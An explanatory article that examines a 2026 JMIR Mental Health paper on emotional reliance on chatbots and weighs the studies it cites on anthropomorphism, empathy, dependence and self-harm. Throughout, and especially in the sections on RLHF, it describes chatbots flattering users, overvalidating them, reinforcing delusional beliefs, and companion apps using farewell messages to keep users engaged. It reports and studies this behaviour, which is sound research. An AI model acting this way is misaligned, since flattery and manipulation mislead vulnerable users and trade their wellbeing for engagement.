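# Emotional bonds with chatbots, dependence and self-harm: the 2026 JMIR Mental Health paper and its evidence

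## What the September 2026 paper says and what kind of paper it is

Many people now turn to chatbots for comfort and company as well as information. In *Tool or Companion?*, Asia Maurich Novelli, Sukhwinder Shergill and Andreia Sofia Teixeira (2026) argue that emotional relationships with chatbots carry psychological risks, particularly for vulnerable people, and that chatbots should support human care, not replace it. *JMIR Mental Health* published the paper on 10 September 2026. The authors' affiliations span psychiatry, computer science and network science (the study of how people or things connect). They include Northeastern University London, the Institute of Psychiatry, Psychology and Neuroscience at King's College London, Kent and Medway Medical School and the University of Lisbon.

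The paper contains no new data. Its authors accurately call it "a synthesis and interpretation of the extant literature". They do not explain how they searched for the 68 works in their reference list, which a systematic review would have to do. The paper's claims can be no stronger than the studies it cites, and the only way to test them is to check those studies.

Maurich Novelli and colleagues had posted an earlier version on 15 April 2026. Few people outside the field noticed either version until 2 October, when the technology news site Futurism ran a story with a headline about chatbots causing serious harm.

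### Chatbots, companion apps and assistants

The chatbots run on large language models. Engineers build such a model by feeding a program a vast quantity of text and adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Before release, companies train the model further to reply like a helpful assistant or a devoted girlfriend, depending on the product. To produce a reply, the model takes in the whole conversation so far, assigns a probability to every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so anything a user wrote ten messages ago, including an expression of a mood or a suspicion, can still affect the next reply.

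Maurich Novelli and colleagues write that the outputs of these models are "not 'wise,' but probabilistic". That is a fair description of the procedure, but a process that runs on probabilities can still produce sound advice, and they cite a randomised trial in which a specially trained chatbot reduced depression and anxiety. Their argument requires only the narrower claim that a fluent, caring reply is no evidence that the chatbot understands or cares.

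Companies sell companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, as friends, partners or characters. They sell general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for many tasks, though some users treat these as companions too. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied companion apps rather than assistants because companies openly market the apps as offering an ongoing emotional relationship. The researchers also note that many of these apps rely on subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising for revenue, so companies earn more from users who stay longer.

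The JMIR paper covers both kinds of product together, which is defensible because people confide in both. But a finding about Replika may not hold for ChatGPT, and the paper often moves between the two kinds without comment.

### The argument, link by link

The process starts when companies design chatbots with warmth, familiarity and a personality. People readily attribute intentions and feelings to anything that behaves socially, a habit called anthropomorphism. The chatbot then offers what the authors call simulated empathy, which is caring language that a model produces from learned patterns without feeling any emotion. When a user confides something painful, the chatbot answers kindly, but it has nothing at stake and bears no responsibility for what follows. The user may be left with an unfounded sense of safety.

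Chatbots are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers people rated higher, and people often prefer warmth and agreement to correction. The authors expect this to cause two problems. The first is overvalidation, which means repeatedly affirming a user's statements or feelings without correction or context. They think it feeds emotional dependence, meaning reliance on the chatbot for comfort, with distress when it is unavailable. The second is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated beliefs at the expense of accuracy, and they worry about its effect on the user's beliefs. They described these mechanisms as "not completely incidental" in the April abstract but had dropped "completely" by September, so they seem to have become more confident on this point.

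The authors describe a feedback loop in which the user's messages shape the chatbot's replies and the replies shape the user's next messages. They say that training and conversation both move the model towards what the user likes, while the user feels understood, trusts it more and comes back more often. The loop amplifies different things in different people. Someone with paranoid or manic symptoms may grow surer of a false belief, someone anxious may keep asking for reassurance, and someone lonely may see even less of other people. The authors add that the loop can begin with an ordinary request for technical support.

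The story is plausible as a whole, but it calls for a little caution because the studies behind it mostly test one link at a time, on different people and different chatbots. If, to use invented numbers, each of five links held for 80% of users, independently of the others, all five would hold for about a third of users (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). So many people use chatbots that even a hundredth of them would be an enormous number. But nobody can work out the true figure from the separate links. That would take studies that follow the same users from the first friendly exchange to whatever happens afterwards.

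Maurich Novelli and colleagues do promise to separate the mechanisms that have direct support from those they offer as hypotheses, and they label two ideas plainly as hypotheses:

- **Asymmetric coregulation.** People calm and steady one another. If someone's nervous system gets used to a partner that is always available and never threatening, the authors suggest, human company may start to feel like harder work.
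- **Substitution.** Over time, reliance on simulated empathy may take the place of human relationships and add to distress.

They cite data for other parts of the argument. People tend to rate AI-written replies as more empathic than human ones, though sometimes less so once they learn that an AI wrote them. Asking a chatbot for more empathy can make it more sycophantic. In a four-week study, participants who trusted a chatbot more also showed more emotional dependence on it. In real chat logs from people who had experienced delusional thinking, the user and chatbot each reinforced false beliefs the other expressed.

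Much of the rest falls somewhere in between, and readers have to judge from the verbs how firm each claim is. The abstract states as fact that a self-reinforcing loop exists, then says that it "may amplify" false beliefs and distress. The claim that the loop exists also deserves some caution. The most direct evidence the paper gives for it comes from simulated users and from those same chat logs, so nobody yet knows how often such a loop forms among users in general.

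### The sentence that made the news

One sentence circulated much more widely than the rest of the paper. In it, the authors describe the use of chatbots for companionship and mental health support as "associated with severe negative outcomes", and list addiction-like attachment, worsening mental health symptoms, harmful advice, and "cases involving self-harm or suicidal acts". They cite three works for the whole list. De Freitas and colleagues measured how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, and how much longer people then keep chatting. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users about their chatbot use and well-being. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health*, checked chatbots' replies to written test prompts against clinical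 guidelines.

The citations support the list only loosely. Harmful advice has the strongest support, because Moore and colleagues collected replies that could endanger a person in crisis, although no patients read them. Zhang and colleagues found lower well-being among people who used chatbots for companionship, which is not the same as worse psychiatric symptoms. Some of their respondents described excessive use and emotional dependence, which is about the closest the three works come to "addiction-like attachment". A behavioural addiction involves loss of control and continued use despite harm, so chatting for another minute after saying goodbye does not qualify. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reported that a review of 12 studies found too little evidence to establish a behavioural addiction.

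None of the three research teams measured self-harm. They mention deaths, lawsuits and similar incidents as background in their introductions. Moore and colleagues describe a teenager's death in February 2024, and De Freitas and colleagues refer to legal disputes involving Character.AI and Chai, another companion app. The JMIR paper's sources for self-harm, the most serious harm on its list, are therefore secondhand, and the three references contain little evidence on suicide. This is a weakness in the citations and doesn't show that the harm is unreal. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* notes, for instance, that clinicians have published case reports of chatbots reinforcing delusional beliefs.

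In statistics, "associated with" means that two things have a measured tendency to go together. Of the three works, only the survey by Zhang and colleagues reports such an association between companionship use and well-being. For the other items, the phrase seems to mean little more than that the two have been mentioned together in the literature.

Dupré (2026) covered the paper for Futurism under the headline "The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms, New Research Finds". This suggests that new research found chatbots were apparently causing harm, but the authors had reinterpreted older research and written of association. The article itself is milder than its headline. Its subheading and opening line both use "linked to", and Dupré also reports the possible benefits. Dupré refers to "extensive" use, a qualification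 that the authors' sentence does not contain.

Maurich Novelli and colleagues had addressed the point. They write that the risk is "not that AI causes psychopathology directly" and that a chatbot acts instead as "an amplifier of existing vulnerabilities". They are denying that chatbots create mental illness from nothing, but their claim still implies that chatbots can cause harm. If a man's paranoia becomes worse than it would have been without the chatbot, then the chatbot is one of the causes of the worsening. They are also not fully consistent in this denial, since their definition of "AI psychosis" (a label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or psychosis linked to chatbot use) allows that chatbots may "exacerbate or induce" psychosis. They argue that chatbots amplify vulnerabilities but did not measure this effect, so the headline is closer to their theory than to their evidence.

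Zhang and colleagues state that their survey cannot establish causality, but Futurism was not alone in describing its results as causal. When the results appeared in a journal, Stanford (2026), where most of the team works, announced that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". The OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, includes an explanatory label stating that chatbot use "has directly led to psychological harm".

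### Association, cause and kinds of study

If a survey finds that people who use a chatbot for company feel worse than people who use it for homework, the result could have at least three explanations. The chatbot may be making them feel worse. People who already feel bad may be seeking out a chatbot to talk to, which researchers call reverse causation. Or a confounder, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, may have caused both the low mood and the chatbot use.

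A one-off survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, though it can show how common a habit is and what tends to go with it. Researchers can adjust for confounders they asked about, as Zhang and colleagues did for age, gender and relationship status, but not for those they didn't ask about, such as a divorce. Surveying the same people a second time helps establish the order of events. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) did this with Character.AI users. If heavier use comes first and lower well-being follows, reverse causation becomes less likely, though a third factor could still cause both.

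In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, or to use different versions of it. The groups should be alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them is evidence of a causal effect. No other design identifies causes as well, but a trial can only do so for what the researchers randomised and the outcomes they measured. De Freitas and colleagues randomised the farewell message, so they can conclude that certain messages caused people to stay longer, but they can't draw a causal conclusion about addiction. The four-week study that linked trust in a chatbot to emotional dependence was also a randomised trial. But researchers can't assign people to trust a chatbot, so that link is an association, as it would be in a survey.

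Trials are also poor at detecting rare and serious harms. If a harm struck one user in 10,000 each month, again an invented figure, researchers running a month-long trial with 1,000 users should expect a tenth of a case, and they would learn almost nothing from finding none. Trials also often exclude the people most at risk, for good ethical reasons. Moore and colleagues point out that the trial in which a chatbot reduced depression and anxiety had screened out anyone with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, and that clinicians reviewed every message the chatbot sent.

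The first evidence of a rare harm is usually a case report, a clinician's account of a single patient. A careful report can establish that a patient fell ill during heavy chatbot use, and the order of events. It can't show whether the patient would have fallen ill without the chatbot, or how many users came to no harm. News stories and court filings have the same limits, usually contain less medical detail, and are more likely to feature striking cases. Chung and colleagues (2026) examined harms reported in the media and concluded that systematic research and formal safety monitoring are needed to learn whether those reports match a real pattern of clinical risk.

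In a simulation, researchers write the user's side of the conversation, or have a second model generate it, and then score the chatbot's replies. Because no human user is involved, they can test dangerous subjects without endangering anyone, and they can send identical messages to many chatbots. But they can only guess how a frightened person would have reacted to the replies. Simulations also go out of date quickly. Moore and colleagues ran their main tests on models from 2023 and 2024, which the companies have since replaced.

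The steps in the JMIR paper's argument rest on quite different mixes of these study designs, and the evidence is stronger for the early steps. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a July 2026 review, grades the evidence claim by claim. It rates with higher confidence the claims that human-like cues make a chatbot feel like a social presence and prompt personal disclosures. It treats dependence and emotional manipulation as documented in some users or scenarios, but still needing stronger causal evidence from studies that follow people over time.

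## Why people respond to a chatbot as if it cared

Anthropomorphism is much older than computers. People apologise to dogs and swear at cars that won't start, but they don't always do so. In *On seeing human* (2007), the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed three causes for this variation. The first is that people know far more about being human than about being anything else, so when an object brings that knowledge to mind, they use it to make sense of the object. The second is the desire to understand and predict whatever they have to deal with. Treating an unreliable machine as if it wanted something can make it seem more predictable. The third is the desire for company, so people who feel cut off from others should be quicker to treat a thing as if it had a mind.

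All three causes plausibly apply to chatbots. A chatbot can hold a fluent conversation, which until recently only humans could do. Its replies vary, and users can't see how it produces them. Many people use it when they are alone.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, provide some direct evidence on the wish for company. They assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. People with a stronger desire to connect tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported that the chats had more impact on their relationships with family and friends. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is only correlational.

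### What makes a chatbot seem human

Designers can deliberately give chatbots human cues. Eyes or a voice may be enough to make people think of a person, according to *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research published by his own business school, Chicago Booth. Memory may be another cue. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that when a chatbot recalls earlier conversations, it builds familiarity and speeds up attachment.

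In text, writing style seems to matter more than the name or picture. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) tested eight versions of a chatbot that combined a human or machine photo, a human or machine name, and human-like or machine-like writing. Human-like writing made the chatbot seem more human. A human photo added a little, and a human name on its own added nothing. But the eight designs together explained less than 2% of the variation in how human the chatbot seemed.

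For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues at Google Research had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards 68% rated it at least somewhat humanlike, 78% empathetic and 75% conscious, but the questionnaire had supplied those words. When participants explained in their own words what had seemed human or not, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% whether the chatbot understood their perspective and 23% its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. The open answers are probably a better guide to what people notice while they chat. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point out that people generally see AI as unable to feel or care, so a person can evidently respond to a chatbot as if it cared without believing that it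 does.

The Google team then varied the chatbot's design for another 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version had a human name, wrote informally with emojis, varied its response time, expressed warmth and asked follow-up questions. People rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the plainest version, and they sent it more messages. But they didn't trust it more. In a game where participants decided how many points to entrust to the chatbot, the two versions received nearly the same number. Some effects differed by country. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend, while in Japan one humanlike version had the opposite effect.

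The experiment is evidence against any general rule that people trust a chatbot more when it seems more human. That conflicts with what Maurich Novelli and colleagues expect, which is that human-like design creates unwarranted trust. It doesn't refute them, because a four-minute chat about cooking can't show how somebody comes to rely on a chatbot over months of talking about a divorce.

### Simulated empathy and the asymmetry argument

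People use the word "empathy" for several different things. Maurich Novelli and colleagues define affective empathy as sharing another person's emotion, such as crying because a friend is grieving. Cognitive empathy means understanding what someone feels without mistaking the feeling for your own. Empathic concern is the motivation to help that can follow from either.

A chatbot can put all three into words. "My heart aches for you" imitates affective empathy, "it sounds as if you felt humiliated" imitates cognitive empathy, and "I want you to get through this" imitates concern. The imitation of cognitive empathy is closest to the real thing, because a model can name a feeling correctly just from patterns in text. *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that AI was better than people at detecting emotions. To share a feeling or want someone to recover, a model would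 need to have feelings and wants, and the JMIR paper assumes that models have neither.

The authors build on this by arguing that a relationship with a chatbot is asymmetric. Between people, both sides have something to lose and must answer for what they say, which keeps the relationship in check, but neither is true of a chatbot. A friend gets tired of hearing the same complaint every night, has to face you after giving terrible advice, and will usually want you to listen eventually. Without these checks, they say, a conversation feels safer than it is. In their view, a chatbot's tirelessness also encourages people to keep relying on it, and someone who only receives empathy gets no practice in giving it.

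The description seems right, but a lack of reciprocity can't be the whole problem, because plenty of good help is one-sided. A client may tell a therapist everything and learn almost nothing in return. But the therapist has professional duties to the client and could lose their licence, so accountability seems the more important part of the argument. Users' feeling of safety is also partly justified, since a chatbot isn't someone they will have to face at work the next day. It is less justified when it comes to privacy. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that people who confided in chatbots expected more privacy than the law guarantees.

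Other researchers think that whether the empathy is real matters much less than whether the person feels comforted and cared for. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) call this view recipient-focused in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Cameron and Inzlicht defended it in a 2024 article, *In praise of empathic AI*. They see a chatbot's tirelessness, which the JMIR paper treats as a concern, as an advantage because a chatbot doesn't burn out or avoid people whose troubles are exhausting, and it is available to people who have nobody else to ask.

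Much of this disagreement is about timescale. Someone can feel better tonight and be worse off in a year, and both matter when judging whether people are helped. The experiments that compare human and AI empathy mostly measure short-term effects.

### Human replies against AI replies

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, ran four experiments with 556 people in total. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by GPT-4 and one by a human, and rated how compassionate the replies were. The human writers were either the best five of ten online volunteers or five trained responders from a Toronto crisis line. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate in every experiment. The difference between AI and the crisis responders was 0.83 points on a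 five-point scale when participants didn't know who had written each reply, and 0.38 when labels told them. They judged the AI reply better 74% of the time without labels and 62% with them.

The comparison is a little unfair to the crisis responders. They train for telephone calls, in which they can ask questions and hear changes in the caller's voice, but the researchers had them write a single reply to a vignette. The raters were also judging replies to a stranger, which is different from receiving a reply themselves.

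A year earlier, Yin, Jia and Wakslak had asked people to describe a complex situation in their own lives, given each of them a reply, and separately varied who wrote it and who was said to have written it. AI-written replies made recipients feel more heard, but recipients felt less heard if they believed the reply came from AI. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were accurate. Researchers have since found the same penalty in other settings. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, an AI label lowered empathy ratings by 0.27 standard deviations, a small effect.

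Outside the laboratory, people usually know whether they are talking to a person or a machine and can choose between them. Wenger and colleagues built their four studies around that choice. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in a described situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that really came from that source. In the fourth, they described events from their own lives and received replies written for them.

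| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and writers picked for empathy | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online strangers | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The ratings use a seven-point scale and cover overall quality in Study 1 and empathy in the others. In all four studies, people chose humans more often but rated the AI replies higher, which Wenger and colleagues call the "AI empathy choice paradox". "Paradox" is a strong word, since a 58% share isn't far above half and about a quarter of the participants in Studies 1 and 4 mostly chose AI. It is also sensible to prefer a person's clumsy letter to a program's polished one if you want somebody to care. AI replies did not reliably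 score higher than good human replies on how connected people felt to the responder or how authentic the reply seemed. However, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, which complicates this explanation, since they can't have chosen humans simply because humans seemed to try harder.

Seven months later, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, reported the opposite preference. In their three studies, 63% to 76% of participants chose AI when asked who they would rather share a recent emotional experience with. The researchers suggest that the results differed because Wenger's participants received one written message, while theirs expected a conversation with a stranger, who might judge them. Participants in the three studies rated humans as more supportive than AI on average, but also as considerably more judgemental.

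In two of the studies, Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned people to a five-minute text chat with an AI or another participant, regardless of which they had asked for. Only people who had chosen AI rated it clearly better than a human. Another language model scored the AI's replies to them as no more empathetic than its replies to anyone else, so the difference seems to come from what people wanted. This casts some doubt on earlier findings that AI is simply better at empathy. The chat also shifted people's preferences, with 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI saying they would choose AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. This shift appeared even among people who had originally asked for a human.

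*Empathy on Demand* (2026), an experiment on verbal harassment, also supports the pragmatic view. Participants felt more heard after reading AI replies than after reading replies from human experts (an average score of 5.43 against 4.15), and more able to cope (5.45 against 3.83). Coping is a more relevant measure than a compassion score, but the researchers measured how able to cope people felt just after reading, not how they managed later.

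In all of these experiments, the human was a stranger. Nobody compared a chatbot with the participant's sister or oldest friend, and those are the relationships at issue in the JMIR paper. That experiment would be hard to run, but without it the results show only that a chatbot can outdo a stranger in a brief exchange.

### How confiding grows out of routine use

In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi and colleagues argue that AI companionship usually starts while people are using AI for other tasks, rather than when a lonely person downloads an app in search of a friend, as is often imagined. Someone asks a general-purpose assistant for help with a tense email, mentions being furious with a colleague, and gets a sympathetic answer. The next time something goes wrong, the assistant is an obvious place to turn. The researchers compare this to a friendship at work, where two people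 start by collaborating and end up confiding in each other. They cite a US survey in which about 25% of users said they had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that put emotional support at roughly 3% of conversations with general-purpose assistants.

Their main evidence is the 28-day trial, conducted with OpenAI, that also linked trust in a chatbot to emotional dependence. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the first fell by 5.4% and the second rose by 9.5%. Preferences barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics.

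Because the researchers randomised the topic, they have good evidence that personal conversations caused the shift. The evidence that people stumble into it is weaker, since the researchers told the personal-topic group what to talk about. The open-ended group is closer to real life, so its smaller shift is probably more relevant. The title also goes further than the data, because people who say in a survey that they would now rather discuss a problem with ChatGPT have changed their preference, which falls well short of dependence.

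Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and followed some of them for six months through diaries, focus groups and exit interviews. Most had started with work, school or planning and gradually moved to personal matters. One participant hadn't noticed the change until the question came up, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" The JMIR paper cites this study for its claim that a harmful feedback loop can start with a request for technical support. The study does show that people can move from practical tasks to personal matters. But the researchers recruited only people who already confided in a chatbot, so they can't tell how common that move is.

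Loneliness is still part of the explanation. Vecchione and colleagues describe loneliness and isolation as dominant motives among their participants, and Shi and colleagues accept that lonely people are overrepresented among those who seek emotional support from AI. Loneliness may better explain why people keep confiding in a chatbot than why they first opened it. Others had friends but didn't want to wear them out with complaints, and one participant couldn't afford $200 for therapy. A warning aimed only at lonely people who use companion apps would miss many of these users.

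### Felt empathy and the therapeutic alliance

Some people who confide in a chatbot describe it as a kind of therapist. Psychologists call the working relationship between a client and a therapist the therapeutic alliance. It consists of an emotional bond and agreement on the goals of treatment and the tasks for reaching them. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, 2025) cites an analysis of nearly 300 studies in which a better alliance went with better results, at a correlation of 0.278. Differences in alliance therefore account for about 8% of the differences in outcome, a modest link that has held up over decades of research.

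People can form a bond with even a simple chatbot. Xu followed 26 university students who used two mental health chatbots, Woebot and Wysa, for two weeks each, and 18 of them reported at least a light bond with one or both. At the time, these programs worked mainly from prewritten pathways and lacked the fluency of a large language model. Feeling close to a chatbot is therefore very weak evidence of how good its help is.

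Goals and tasks are harder for a chatbot to provide, but not impossible. Woebot and Wysa offer exercises based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which gives them something like a treatment plan. A general-purpose assistant has no such plan unless the user asks for one. A therapist also has to challenge the habits that keep a client unhappy, even when the client doesn't want to hear it, whereas the way companies train chatbots tends to make them agree with users. Maurich Novelli and colleagues add that a caring reply does not supply professional accountability, clinical judgement or boundaries.

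A program can't provide accountability itself, but people can add it, as clinicians did in the depression and anxiety trial by checking every message. A general-purpose assistant may give replies that sound just as kind without a clinician reading them.

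## How training makes chatbots agree with their users

Nobody can write a complete rule for what makes a chatbot's answer good, so companies collect people's judgements of answers and train the model on those. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this in three steps.

First, the model writes two answers to the same message and a person picks the better one. Engineers then use many such comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer people will pick. The reward model gives each answer a score, called its reward. If answers A and B have rewards rA and rB, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers A is:

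P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

When the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as A's lead grows. In the last step, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Engineers also apply a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because a chatbot tuned on reward alone can produce answers that score well without being good.

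In the ideal case, this tuning multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward ÷ penalty weight), then scales the results to add up to one (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*).

The effect can be strong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a chatbot validates what a user has said half the time and corrects it the other half. If raters prefer the validating answer 60% of the time, the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. With a penalty weight of 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of the validating answer by exp(4.05), or about 58. The tuned chatbot then validates the user about 98% of the time, even though raters preferred the correction 40% of the time.

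The result depends heavily on the penalty, and also on the starting point. With a penalty weight of 1, the split would be 60 to 40, the same as among the raters. If the original model had validated only 1% of the time, the strong tuning would raise that to 37%. If 60% of raters had preferred the correction, the same tuning would have nearly eliminated the validating answer. RLHF amplifies raters' preferences, so whether it produces sycophancy depends on what those preferences are.

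Shapira and colleagues tested this on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. A chatbot trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than its earlier version.

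Raters may lean towards agreement because people favour information that supports what they already believe, and because validation feels good in the short term, as Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Technological folie à deux*. They call the result "proxy failure", because a quick approval rating is used as a measure of a person's long-term good but can differ from it. Shapira and colleagues suspect the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, since people who share a mistake with the chatbot will tend to reward it. They did not test this, but it seems a good reason to be wary of training on users' ratings of their own chats.

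### Sycophancy and overvalidation

The JMIR paper attributes two overlapping but distinct behaviours to this process. One is sycophancy, as when a user preparing a pub quiz writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the chatbot agrees with this false belief, replying, "Yes, Sydney is the capital, and it makes a great first question."

Suppose a user is annoyed that a friend took four hours to answer a text. The chatbot says, "You're right to feel hurt. You deserve friends who put you first." It says much the same after the next two late replies and never mentions that the friend may have been at work. This is overvalidation, because although the hurt is real and the chatbot has said nothing that could be checked and found false, it has left out context that a sensible friend would have supplied. The repetition is part of the problem, since a single reply like this would be ordinary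 kindness.

Sycophancy is easier to measure on factual questions because researchers can compare answers with the facts. For personal conflicts they need another standard, such as what other people would say. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford used human judgments to test 11 models in a *Science* paper published in March 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the research, human respondents endorsed the conduct of people asking for advice 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often. English-language reports gave the difference as "49% more often", which would be a much smaller gap. Lee's reading fits the other reported figures better, since the most agreeable model scored 94%, 55 points above the human average.

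The Stanford team also used about 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Most commenters on each post had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Reddit commenters can misjudge people and may be harsher than a friend would be, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### What raters preferred in 2023

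*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the classic demonstration that human feedback can favour sycophancy. The team, mostly at Anthropic, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, they discussed it under that poet's name, even though they could identify the right one if asked. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

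The researchers tested whether raters had encouraged this by analysing 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human comparisons that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected raters' choices with the others held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of those choices. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

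They then wrote messages stating 266 common misconceptions and compared different replies. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a simple correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic reply, because the correction offered no explanation and the researchers had selected each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The raters couldn't look anything up, so some probably chose the sycophantic reply because they believed it, not because it flattered them.

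Sharma and colleagues' results on training were mixed. Two kinds of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. But when the researchers instead selected high-scoring answers from an earlier model, two of the three kinds they measured decreased. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it. These models are now several generations old, so the study is best read as evidence of how the problem can arise.

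### Training a model to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of warmth directly. They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound warmer while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. This method, called supervised fine-tuning, uses no rater or reward model.

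The researchers gave the original and warmer models the same questions on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised them by these amounts on average:

| Questions | Added errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
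| Trivia | 4.9 |

The overall increase was 7.43 points. The abstract's range of 10 to 30 points lies above all of these averages, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect.

When the researchers added a sentence expressing the user's sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and 12.1 when the message contained both a wrong belief and an emotion. A sad user with a wrong belief is therefore among the users most likely to get a bad answer from a warm model, and the JMIR paper raises concerns about the same kind of user.

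As a control, the researchers retrained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone doesn't explain the extra errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before and, with one exception among the smallest, scored nearly as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A developer who ran only those tests could easily miss the extra errors.

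The sadness effect appeared in models that Ibrahim and colleagues had retrained, whereas Maurich Novelli and colleagues discuss asking a chatbot for more empathy. When the Oxford researchers instructed three models to be warmer instead of retraining them, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent. The test messages were also rather artificial, since few people say they are sad and then ask a trivia question. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate the risk. They also note that companies may train their products in more sophisticated ways, and suggest examples of warm but honest disagreement as a possible remedy.

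### Is the agreement incidental?

According to the JMIR paper, these behaviours are "not incidental", but come from rewarding warmth in training. The newest large test of that claim, from Meta, had less clear-cut results. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) first distinguished sycophancy from agreeing with someone who is right. They took three datasets in which people had compared answers, graded how much each answer agreed with the user, and then checked which answers people had chosen.

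| Comparisons | More agreeable answer chosen | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, an open site where users vote on answers | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

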